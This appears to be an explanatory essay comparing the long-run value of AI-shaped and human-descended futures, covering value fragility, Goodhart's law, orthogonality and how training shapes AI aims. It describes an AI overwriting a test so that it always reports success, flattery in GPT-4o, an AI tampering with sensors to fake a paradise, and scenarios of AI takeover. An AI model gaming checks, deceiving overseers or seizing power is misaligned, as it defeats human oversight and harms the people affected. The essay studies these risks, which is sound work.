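# Would futures shaped by AI be recognisably valuable to humans, and would human descendants do better?

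## What exactly is being compared, and by whose standards?

Writers on AI safety and moral philosophy have argued for decades about how valuable the long-run future would be if AI systems, rather than people, shaped it. Pessimists expect advanced AI systems to have goals no human would value, and expect human descendants to stay similar enough to us that their future would be worth having. Their critics reply that AI systems would absorb much of human culture, or that human descendants would become so different from us that the contrast with AI would disappear.

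Two imagined civilisations, each ten thousand years from now, illustrate the comparison. In one, AI systems run everything from mines on Mercury to computing stations around Jupiter. They design, trade and expand, and no human has had a say for most of those ten thousand years. It is unclear whether anything there enjoys its existence or makes anything like music. In the other, the same places belong to descendants of people alive today, some four hundred generations on and about as distant from us as we are from early farmers. Many of them run as software or have reworked their own brains. They speak no language we would know, and some of their daily habits would shock us.

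It is easy to prefer the human-descended civilisation. That preference may be based on good evidence about what each civilisation would want, or on little more than a sense of kinship.

The idea that machines might inherit the world as children do goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Mind Children* (1988) expected culture to break free of human biology and pass from one generation of machines to the next. Leithauser, reviewing the book for the *New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), admired it but thought it said too little about the darker moral implications. An AbeBooks blurb for Moravec's follow-up book quotes him as expecting machines to "share our goals and values", and much of the later argument is about whether they would. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known statement of the pessimists' view, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that without detailed inheritance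 from human morals, the future would contain almost nothing of worth. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs it would be acceptable to hand the future to. The economist Robin Hanson took up Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he called future AIs "literally our descendants", and in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) he put part of the fear of AI down to prejudice.

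### The terms

Values here are final aims, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Someone may want money to buy a house, and the house to live near friends, in which case only the friendship is a final aim. Two civilisations can share nearly all their intermediate aims, such as energy, materials and security, and none of their final ones, so knowing that machines are busy and successful tells us very little about their final aims. Value space is the range of all sets of final aims a mind could have. Humans disagree about values, but human values all fall within some region of that space.

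An unaligned AI is one whose aims are not those its makers intended. This definition leaves open what its aims are. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* applies the word to systems that do not share human preferences, which is a slightly different test. For example, an AI that carried out the wishes of a murderous dictator who had commissioned it would be aligned with its maker, but its aims would conflict badly with the preferences of nearly everyone else.

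Human descendants are the successors of present people by birth, culture or enhancement. The term includes uploaded and modified humans and excludes AI systems built from scratch. What someone is made of does not determine whether they count. Leithauser describes one of Moravec's imagined procedures, in which a robot surgeon models a thin layer of a patient's brain in software and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the model. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, until the whole mind runs on a machine. The resulting person counts as a human descendant because their aims came from a human life.

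Hanson draws the boundary differently. In the Quillette essay he defines "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, so culture counts, and AIs that absorb our culture carry our genes. A blog post, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), objects that this conflates two kinds of inheritance. Machines would inherit ideas but no DNA, and the DNA lineage has its own stake in whether it continues. The post adds that such a loose definition would also make the bacteria we excrete our descendants. This objection counts against Hanson's claim that evolution gives us reason to favour AIs as offspring. But AIs might still share our values, since values could be passed on through culture alone, and reserving "descendants" for the human line does not rule that out.

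A future is recognisably valuable if informed people today would see it as good, even if its customs and inhabitants were strange to them. The pessimists don't object to strangeness. Yudkowsky says that if things go right, the galaxy will hold beings whose pleasures he could not begin to share. He welcomes that future and expects the failed one to be dull.

### Three standards of judgement

The simplest standard is what people actually value now, but this includes more than one concern. Barnett distinguishes care for the people alive today from care for the survival of the human species, and shows that the two can conflict sharply. Suppose that delaying a cure for ageing by a century would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cared most about the species would accept the delay, although billions of people would die in the meantime, while someone who cared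 most about people alive today would refuse.

A more demanding standard is an agent's values on reflection, meaning what the agent would endorse after fuller information and careful thought. In an essay on Hanson's views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery. On a traditional view of moral progress, Aristotle would have changed his mind if someone could have explained to him why he was wrong. If so, abolition was a gain by the values he would have held on reflection, though a loss by those he professed. Hanson doubts that reasoning of this kind had much to do with how values have changed.

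Carlsmith also warns against arguing from the fact that we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values for us. Almost any being is glad to have the values it has, and a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering would be glad too. We should ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they didn't. For the far future, this means judging both an AI-shaped civilisation and a civilisation of human descendants by our own values on reflection, rather than by theirs. But nobody can complete that reflection, and different people might reach different conclusions.

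An impartial standard counts the welfare of any being that has welfare, whatever its ancestry. It needs an account of which beings are moral patients, meaning that their welfare or preferences matter for their own sake. Barnett distinguishes two utilitarian versions of this standard. Hedonistic utilitarians count conscious experience, while preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences, so on their view it may matter little whether a being is conscious.

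The same future can be good by one of these standards and bad by another. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious AIs who want to make paperclips and feel satisfaction when they succeed. He finds nothing contradictory in the idea, and compares the desire for a paperclip with a person's desire for a luxury watch. If there are trillions of such beings and their lives go well, their future is very good by the impartial standard. It fails by the standard of what people value now, since it contains no love, art or curiosity, and perhaps no humans. The standard of values on reflection could go either way, because some people might conclude that satisfaction is what counts whatever its object, and others that satisfaction in something pointless is worth little. If the AIs were not conscious, a hedonist would give their future no value, while a preference utilitarian might value it almost as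 much as before.

Conversely, human descendants might create a future that pleases a present-day voter but appals an impartial observer, if they carry two current habits to other planets. Barnett observes that people today mostly want wild habitats left natural, though utilitarianism generally favours intervening to help the animals in them. And people most often bring extra conscious creatures into existence to use them, as in farming for meat.

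"Recognisably valuable" is a standard between what people value now and what they would value on reflection. A future meets it if people today would value that future once they knew the facts. A future can therefore be good by the impartial standard without being recognisably valuable.

### What "the bulk of outcomes" can mean

The claim that most AI-shaped outcomes would be worthless has at least three readings. It could mean that the outcome would probably be worthless, or that most of the matter and energy in use would go to worthless ends. It could also be about expected value, the average worth of the outcomes weighted by their probability, in which case the question is where most of that value comes from.

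Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes. On a scale where 0 is an empty universe and 1 is a very good future, ninety are worth 0.01 each and ten are worth 1 each.

| Outcomes | Worth of each | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| All 100 | | 0.109 |

Nine in ten outcomes are nearly worthless, but the expected value is 0.109, more than ten times the value of the typical outcome. About 92% of that expected value comes from the ten good outcomes. If a human-descended future had an expected value of 0.2 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the AI future would be worth a little over half as much, despite its 90% failure rate.

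In the same example, turning just one of the ninety poor outcomes into a good one would raise the expected value by 0.0099, slightly more than the 0.009 gained by doubling the worth of all ninety. Outcomes can also be worth less than zero, because a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. If one of the ninety were worth −10, it would cancel the contribution of the ten good outcomes.

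Two people can agree on every physical fact about a future and still disagree a hundredfold about its worth, because they differ on how value depends on resources. Suppose AI systems use 99% of the reachable stars for something worthless, and human descendants live well around the other 1%. If value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, as it does for a total utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, this future is worth about 0.01. If what matters is that humanity survives and flourishes, it may be worth nearly 1, since 1% of the stars is far more than anyone needs for that.

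### Takeover, coexistence and obedience

"A future shaped by AI" can mean three different political arrangements, and arguments about one often slide into conclusions about another.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the future without human consent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry about this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, summarises the expected result as an AI whose wants are "incomprehensibly alien", with human extinction as the default.

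AI systems might instead have aims of their own and live under law among humans, who keep their property and political rights. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is content to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system because he expects them to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. Hanson also expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs much as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted, because laws that protect humans may stop binding AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power. If Carlsmith is right, coexistence may be only a stage on the way to takeover, and the value of the long-run future would depend on the AIs' own aims.

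The remaining possibility is AI that does what humans ask. Even if the machines do all the work, the future is still human-descended, and its worth depends on what people ask for. Barnett expects them to ask mainly for comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. In that case, even whether the working AIs are conscious would depend mostly on which kind is cheaper to run, and little on moral choice.

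How a civilisation came to power is also separate from what it is like. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, people who fear AIs more than they fear future humans believe both that AIs are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and seize property, and that AIs are more likely to have values whose pursuit would leave a future worth almost nothing. Either could be true without the other. Moravec told *Wired* in 1995, in an extract kept by Elon University, that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison fits a world in which people live out their lives and machines carry on afterwards, but not a massacre, which would be a terrible wrong even if the killers went on to build a splendid civilisation.

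### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim. If the thesis is true, we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself what is worth wanting. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to ends. A system with an excellent model of the world and the aim of making paperclips will use the model to make paperclips. If it considers adopting a different aim, it will judge the change by its current aim and reject it, because fewer paperclips would result.

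Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily notice that its aims were mistaken, because the standard we would judge them by exists in human brains and need not exist in the machine. Some philosophers are unpersuaded because they suspect that a mind good enough at reasoning in general would also reason well about morality. They would still have to show that it would act on its conclusions.

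Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it is about which aims are possible, not which are likely. Yudkowsky's phrase "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" likewise counts possible minds. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is sorted because the factory packs it that way. To get from orthogonality to a forecast, one would have to show both that most possible values are worthless by our standards and that the way people build AIs selects among them more or less at random. Barnett accepts that an AI could want only paperclips, but he sees little reason to expect this from systems whose pretraining consists largely of learning to predict human writing.

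The orthogonality thesis is no reason to favour human descendants either. As far as the thesis goes, uploaded descendants who made themselves a thousand times cleverer could also end up wanting almost anything.

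## Would slightly different values produce a nearly worthless future?

Developers are unlikely to get an AI's values exactly right, so it matters a great deal how good the future would be if they got them nearly right. Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly different values would be worth little by ours. If this is true, an AI with slightly wrong values could be about as bad as a paperclip maximiser. Otherwise, an AI-run future might be quite good even if alignment were imperfect.

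### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky estimated that *Value is Fragile* relied on three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and the essay mostly states conclusions. Its argument has four premises.

1. Human value has many components, and for more than one of them, losing that component alone would leave the future worthless.
2. These components are products of human evolution, and most possible minds would lack some of them.
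3. Valuable things come about because an agent values them and acts to produce them.
4. If no powerful agent values a component any longer, nothing remains that would bring it back.

So if the agents who control the future lack one of the essential components, the future will be worth almost nothing and will stay that way.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with examples. A mind with almost all human values but no boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would find the best possible experience and replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Each replay might be wonderful, but the future would contain nothing else. Another mind might care about the feelings humans enjoy but not about whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything we value except conscious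 experience, and so make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He also says that some single losses would destroy all value but that not every loss would, a qualification that summaries of the essay tend to omit.

Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect human boredom in other minds, even if any successful mind has to explore. He points to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a standard topic in AI research. An efficient agent new to a city would try different restaurants only while the likely benefit of finding a better one outweighed the drawbacks of looking, and would then eat at the same place every night. Boredom makes humans want novelty for its own sake, long after searching has stopped being useful, because evolution happened to give us that drive.

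He uses the third premise to answer people who pride themselves on welcoming alien civilisations. He thinks they imagine aliens who are already sentient, curious and free, and overlook how many human values this assumes. A strange and wonderful future, he argues, will happen only if some agent wants it and works for it.

The examples don't fully support the conclusion, because in each of them a component of value is missing altogether, not just given slightly too much or too little weight. Extending the argument to slight differences requires explaining how powerful optimisation affects aims that nearly match human ones.

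### How strong optimisation separates similar aims

Education and health are hard to measure, so schools track test scores and phones count steps. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses examples like these to introduce the harm of maximising a stand-in for what we care about. A school that starts to aim at test scores will probably teach better at first. If it pushes harder, it will drop music and drill students on past papers, and if nothing stops it, it will leak the answers. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

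The mildest version of Goodhart's law applies to any inexact measure. Part of the top scorers' results comes from error, so they are good but not as good as they look. Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Two measures may agree in every situation anyone has observed, but an optimiser pushes the world far outside that range, where nothing guarantees that they still agree. An agent that gives no weight to something will also sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in what it does value.

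Suppose humans value three goods, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and a future that devotes resources a, b and c to them has a value of (abc)^(1/3). With one unit of resources in total, the best division gives each good a third, for a value of 1/3, which the table below counts as 100%.

An AI that instead maximises a^0.4 × b^0.3 × c^0.3 divides the resources in proportion to those exponents, spending 0.4 on a and 0.3 on each of b and c. Human value is then (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3)^(1/3), or about 0.330, which is 99% of the maximum.

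| AI's weights on a, b, c | Human value kept |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 99% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001 | 19% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 (omits c) | 0% |

The kind of error matters more than its size. The AI that puts 0.8 on a is further from human values than the AI that omits c, measured by the total change in the three weights (0.93 versus 0.67). Yet it still produces more than half of the value humans could have had, while the AI that omits c produces none. Giving c a weight of even one thousandth would preserve about a fifth of that value.

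The harm from an omission may also be delayed. Suppose the AI that omits c takes charge of a poor world, where each good gets 0.1 units of resources and the remaining 0.7 are unused. It maximises (ab)^(1/2) and uses up the unused resources before taking anything from c.

| a and b, each | c | AI's score, % of its maximum | Human value, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
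| 0.49 | 0.02 | 98% | 51% |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

During most of this process, people would see the value of their world nearly triple and might reasonably conclude that the AI shared their values. They would then lose all of that value while the AI gained the last tenth of its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the AI's reward function covers only some of the attributes. They give the exact conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. They also find that the person can do better by revising the AI's objective along the way. In the table above, someone who could add c to the AI's aims at the second row would lose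 very little, but nobody could do this after an AI takeover.

### Aims that include every human good

An AI that cares about everything we care about is not necessarily safe. The 99% result depends on the AI combining the goods by multiplying them, as humans do. Suppose it keeps the same weights but adds the goods instead, maximising 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.3c. It still values all three in nearly the right proportions. But each unit of resources adds 0.4 to its total if spent on a and only 0.3 if spent on b or c, so the AI spends everything on a, and human value falls to zero because b and c are zero.

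Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that training guarantees an AI whose valuation rises with every good humans value. The frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody could increase one good without reducing another. Almost any outcome on the frontier may be the favourite of some such AI, and the worst such AI can reduce human value to the lowest level on the frontier. The companion post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* gives the example of an AI running a restaurant on a fixed budget. Like the owners, the AI cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many dreadful meals as possible.

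Even an AI that agrees with humans about most situations could choose a disastrous one. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The AI agrees exactly with its makers about the three safe settings, but it scores the crash 1.0 where they score it 0. A powerful optimiser therefore chooses the crash, the setting it rates highest. Cross and colleagues prove that, in any finite world where humans regard no state as perfect, pursuing an aim that differs from human values about only one state can lead to the worst state of all.

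These theorems show that disastrous near misses exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. The companion post acknowledges this and calls one of its constructions unnatural. It adds that one can make the estimated probability as large or as small as one likes by choosing which aims to count as simple.

A small difference in values does little harm if the AI's valuation of every possible state of the world is within some small amount ε of ours. The AI rates the state it chooses at least as highly as it rates our favourite. It may overrate its own choice by up to ε and underrate ours by up to ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than ours by our values, however hard it optimises. But the two valuations must be this close for every state, including those nobody has thought of, and according to the companion post, it is doubtful that any training method could guarantee this.

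So the phrase "slightly different values" is too vague to settle the question. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that people who warn about misspecified goals should choose between. The weaker claim is that every misspecified goal would be dangerous at some amount of optimisation, which may differ between goals. The stronger claim is that a single amount would be dangerous for all of them. Both claims are false in the three-goods example, because the AI with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is harmless at any amount of optimisation. The AI that omits c is harmless up to 90% of its maximum score and ruinous at 100%.

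### What else has to be true

Carlsmith distinguishes value fragility from several other claims that writers on AI risk tend to combine with it, though each could be true without the others.

| Claim | Content | How it could be true alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value fragility | A future optimised intensely for slightly different values on reflection would be worth little by ours | A slightly different mind that pushed hard would ruin the future, but all minds agree after reflection, none pushes hard, and groups of them restrain one another |
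| Non-convergent reflection | Agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions still differ somewhat after reflection | Two thinkers end up with slightly different weights on the same goods, and each finds the other's ideal future nearly perfect |
| Real-world extreme optimisation | Sophisticated agents with mature technology will in fact optimise that intensely | Every powerful agent pushes as hard as it can for the same good aims |
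| Multipolar fragility | A future intensely optimised by many agents, all slightly different from us, would be worth little by our values | Any one of them would have made a good future alone, but together they waste nearly everything in conflict |

Carlsmith notes that if value is fragile and people's values would not converge on reflection, each of us has reason to fear other people's ideal futures as well as an AI's. But pessimism about AI does not depend on non-convergence, because an AI could act without reflecting. If it filled the galaxy with paperclips when, on reflection, it would have preferred staples, the result would be no better for us.

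The pessimist's argument depends on extreme optimisation, which Carlsmith doubts we can take for granted. Many writers assume that any superintelligent agent will behave as though it were maximising a single numerical score, but he regards this as a substantial hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Researchers have also proposed designs that optimise less. A quantilizer, for instance, picks an action from the best few per cent by its own measure instead of the single best, and Cross and colleagues treat their theorems as a reason to prefer such designs. But whoever is in charge may not keep to such a design, since a less optimised world is worse from their point of view.

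In a multipolar future, many agents with different values share power and none is in control. Carlsmith reports that people often find the fragility of value less worrying in such a future, but he hasn't found a strong reason why they should. A hundred AI systems that divide up the universe might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which would be no better than filling it with paperclips alone. Variety isn't enough to make a future valuable, since static never repeats and is still worthless.

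The three-goods example suggests when having many agents would help. If three AIs share the resources equally and each wants only one good, different from the others', every good gets a third of the resources. Human value is then at its maximum, although any one of these AIs alone would have reduced it to zero. This result depends on two conditions. First, every good needs an agent that wants it. If none wants c, value stays at zero however many agents there are. Second, the goods must still be valuable when they occur in different places. If happiness, freedom and variety have to occur together in the same lives, three separate regions that each contain only one of them are worth nothing.

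Carlsmith also considers whether rivals might keep each agent below the extreme, at perhaps 90% of what it could achieve, but he can't think of a convincing case. The AI that omits c comes close, since humans keep 82% if something stops it at 90%. But that only works if the restraint protects c in particular, as a strong property right might. A smaller budget would not help, because the AI would still spend none of it on c.

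### Doubts about the paperclip picture

Paperclips are a poor test of value fragility because they are very different from anything humans want. Pursuing either paperclips or human values, even mildly, produces little of the other. Carlsmith suggests considering an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but whose concepts of these are slightly off. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise, or in what circumstances, before it behaved drastically differently from one with the right concepts.

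The paperclip maximiser's aims are also linear in resources, so the billionth galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. An AI might instead get 99% of what it wants from a modest amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. This is less reassuring if the AI wants many things. It might satisfy nine desires with a single planet and still take the galaxy for the tenth, because the desire that is hardest to satisfy will end up using most of the resources.

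The paperclip maximiser also has only one goal. Humans value many things that interact in complicated ways, and AI systems might too. Carlsmith accepts this but warns against concluding much from it. An AI could value many things without valuing any that we do, and one that does value something of ours may still produce little of it if it gets more value from pursuing other aims, like the AI that adds up the goods.

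Finally, the paperclip maximiser cares equally about all times, whereas an AI might care only about the next few years. Such an AI might still be dangerous, since if it could seize power within a year, it would have reason to do so even if its goals covered only five years. But we could infer little from its values about what would happen to the world after that.

These features affect whether an AI would try to take over as well as what it would do afterwards. Carlsmith points out that fragility isn't needed to explain an easy takeover. An AI that could take control without risk might do so for the last 1% of what it wanted, even if a human-run world already gave it the other 99%. If a takeover would be risky, fragility matters a great deal. If value is fragile, an AI whose values differed slightly from ours would find our ideal future almost worthless, and we would find its ideal future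 almost worthless too, so it would have little to lose by fighting. An AI that was content with a modest share would have much less reason to gamble.

### Would learned values have missing pieces?

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that small differences in values may do no harm. Even after long reflection, human values would probably cover a region of value space rather than a single point. One person might end up at different places in that region depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values fall somewhere inside it, a future run by that AI is no worse in expectation than one run by some other human. Developers would then only need to get an AI's values close enough to human values, though nobody knows how close that is.

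Grace thinks Yudkowsky uses "fragile" in an odd way. His examples show that removing a component of value entirely destroys the value, which implies little about small changes. Human faces would also count as fragile in this sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But systems that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated portraits and found almost none with obviously abnormal features. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guesses that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after machine learning had changed the method.

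She also asks for an example of values close enough to ours to survive extensive training that would still lead to disaster. She considers an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, and finds it hard to believe that either would be a catastrophe, even on the scale of the whole cosmos.

The best reply is that small errors everywhere are harmless, as the 2ε argument shows, but training would not produce errors of that kind. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding outcomes that look good to them. In ordinary situations, outcomes that look good usually are good, and the AI's values match ours almost perfectly. But if the AI can tamper with cameras and sensors, the outcome that looks best may be one in which the sensors show a paradise while the world is in ruins. The AI has learned to judge outcomes by what humans believe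 about the world instead of by how the world is. This mistake has no visible effect in nearly all cases, but in a few it makes the AI's judgement completely wrong, and a strong optimiser will seek out those few. This also gives Grace the example she asked for.

According to this reply, the generated faces show only that AI systems can produce new examples like the ones they have seen. Optimisation is a different task. If a developer searches for the image that a face-recognition program rates as most face-like, the result isn't a face. An AI that looked for the highest-scoring state of the universe would be doing a similar search, whereas one that merely imitated the behaviour of decent people would be like the portrait generator.

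Grace is right that Yudkowsky's examples do not show that small errors in values are fatal, but as her critics correctly point out, an error can be small on average and enormous in the cases an optimiser would choose. The disagreement is now about two empirical questions: which errors training produces, and how hard the resulting systems search.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a more recent argument for a kind of fragility, one that has little to do with AI. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, they ask how many of the futures open to a surviving humanity would achieve most of the value it could have achieved. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between extinction, which counts as 0, and the best future we could realistically hope for, which counts as 1. A future has value 0.3 if a guarantee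 of it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of that best future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if its value is more than 0.5.

They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A single bad factor can then ruin an otherwise excellent future. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Many modest shortfalls have a similar effect, since ten factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.11. If five factors each fall at random between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand exceeds about 0.48.

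This differs from the three-goods example, where taking the cube root keeps the result on the same scale as its parts. With a tenth root, ten factors at 0.8 would give a value of 0.8. The two formulas rank futures in the same order and differ only in how much lower they score the worse ones. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, the plain product implies that a future at 80% on all ten counts is no better than a gamble with an 11% chance of perfection and an 89% chance of extinction. Readers who would much prefer the guaranteed future have reason to doubt the plain product. Under either formula, a single factor of zero still makes the total value zero. The model also leaves out futures worse than nothing, because no factor can fall below zero.

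Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. To test such views, they describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely in or near our solar system, with no war and very little suffering. An easygoing view counts this future as mostly great, but they argue that most plausible views are fussy.

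The clearest case is a view on which value grows in proportion to resources. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even filling every reachable galaxy might not be enough, because the best uses of matter and energy may be many times better than ordinary good ones. If so, a universe full of merely pleasant lives would still miss most of the possible value.

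Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most views that place an upper limit on value are fussy too, although they seem less so. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, our contribution is too small for the limit to affect it, and value is again roughly proportional to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends largely on how the view treats bad things. Suppose the view scores good and bad separately and sets the limits low enough for one flourishing solar system to count as mostly great. One solar system's worth of misery, scattered across billions of galaxies, would then be enough to stop the whole future from being mostly great.

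A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. A million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of joy would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a serious objection. But the proportional view has consequences that are at least as hard to accept. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than they are in any theory of how value adds up across galaxies.

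If the fussy views are right, human-run futures lose most of their value as well. Contented, well-meaning human descendants could make almost all of the mistakes that Moorhouse and MacAskill list. They might own conscious digital beings as property, or give them votes and be outnumbered. They might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships when those things matter, or with striving, accomplished beings when only bliss matters. They might let whoever reaches a star system first keep it. The inhabitants of such a future might never notice anything wrong.

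Anyone who expects an AI future to be nearly worthless because a single flaw would ruin it therefore has to apply the same standard to our descendants. If the average human-run future is worth 0.03, an AI takeover that reduced the future's value to nothing would lose 0.03, not 1. The comparison then depends on each civilisation's small chance of reaching a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society might reach one by deliberately aiming for what is best, and they allow that a society run by AI systems could do so too. If human descendants had a 2% chance and AI systems had a 0.5% chance, the human-run future would be worth about four times as much in expectation, although both would almost certainly fall far short of the best.

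## What kind of values does AI training tend to produce?

Whether an AI would leave out something humans care about depends on how people make it. Developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers inside a network until its behaviour scores well. Any aims the system has are by-products of that process rather than something a person wrote down.

### How developers make a current model

A language model is first pretrained, which means the developer feeds a network an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, and has it predict each next word or piece of a word. After every guess, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved the guess. Kirgis (2025) explains in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* that nobody has to label the data, because any word in the text can serve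 as the answer. The result is a very good auto-complete engine, which will continue a love letter or a ransom note depending on which it is given. It has no single set of aims yet, but to predict people well it has to learn what they want and what they mean by words such as "honest".

Developers then train the model towards a character, usually that of a helpful assistant. They show it examples of requests with good replies. The model then writes pairs of replies to the same request, people judge which is better, and a second network learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever that network scores highly. Some companies also describe the intended character in writing. UC San Diego's *Lecture4 alignment* gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution as examples. At this stage a model might come to care about the qualities in the description, or about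 pleasing the judges. The lecture notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for flattery, and compares this with Instagram and TikTok recommending more of what people already like.

The most recent addition to AI training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model may learn to solve problems, or to get the score by any available means. For example, a program can pass a badly designed test by overwriting it with a line that always reports success.

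When developers train a model for character, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result gives each reply a probability proportional to p × e^(r/β), where p is the reply's probability before this training, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This training therefore selects among behaviours the model already had, because a reply it would never have given has p = 0 and stays at zero. Two replies with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities.

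*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* pictures the model as a market in which traders bet on the next word. Pretraining bankrupts the traders who bet badly. A few examples of helpfulness then move money from traders who expect a grumpy reply to traders who expect a willing one, but both groups were already rich. If this is right, the assistant is a character that the model learned from human writing and could play before it saw those examples.

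### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will produce aims no human would share. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. It gave them a liking for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well in their surroundings. Their descendants invented ice cream, contraception and sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Hanson disagrees with the book, but in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) he summarises this part of its argument as follows: even if you know how selection or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became large once technology improved.

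The book's online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels to explain how such gaps arise. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and pass on its genes, but the plan requires concepts of winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive long before any of them had a brain capable of such planning, so selection produced an urge to hide nuts. This urge works well enough, although a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of what they hide. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also strengthens whatever is easiest to build and immediately useful, and that flattery in language models is an urge of this kind.

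The argument has four premises.

1. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims would lead to the same behaviour.
2. Among those aims, training tends to produce the easiest one to build, which is usually a stand-in for the intended aim.
3. The stand-in and the intended aim come apart when the mind becomes cleverer and has new options.
4. What the mind then wants is worth almost nothing by the standard of the intended aim.

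The first premise is hard to dispute, because an AI that wants to help people and one that wants people to press a thumbs-up button will act alike as long as people press the button only after receiving real help.

The second is more doubtful, because the squirrel's problem was a lack of concepts, and a pretrained model has plenty. Another difference is that selection could influence behaviour only in two steps. It shaped innate drives over many generations, and those drives then shaped what each animal learned to do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects AI developers to face only one step, because they can choose the reward themselves. He thinks this is probably an advantage, but adds that nobody yet knows which reward to choose for a very powerful system.

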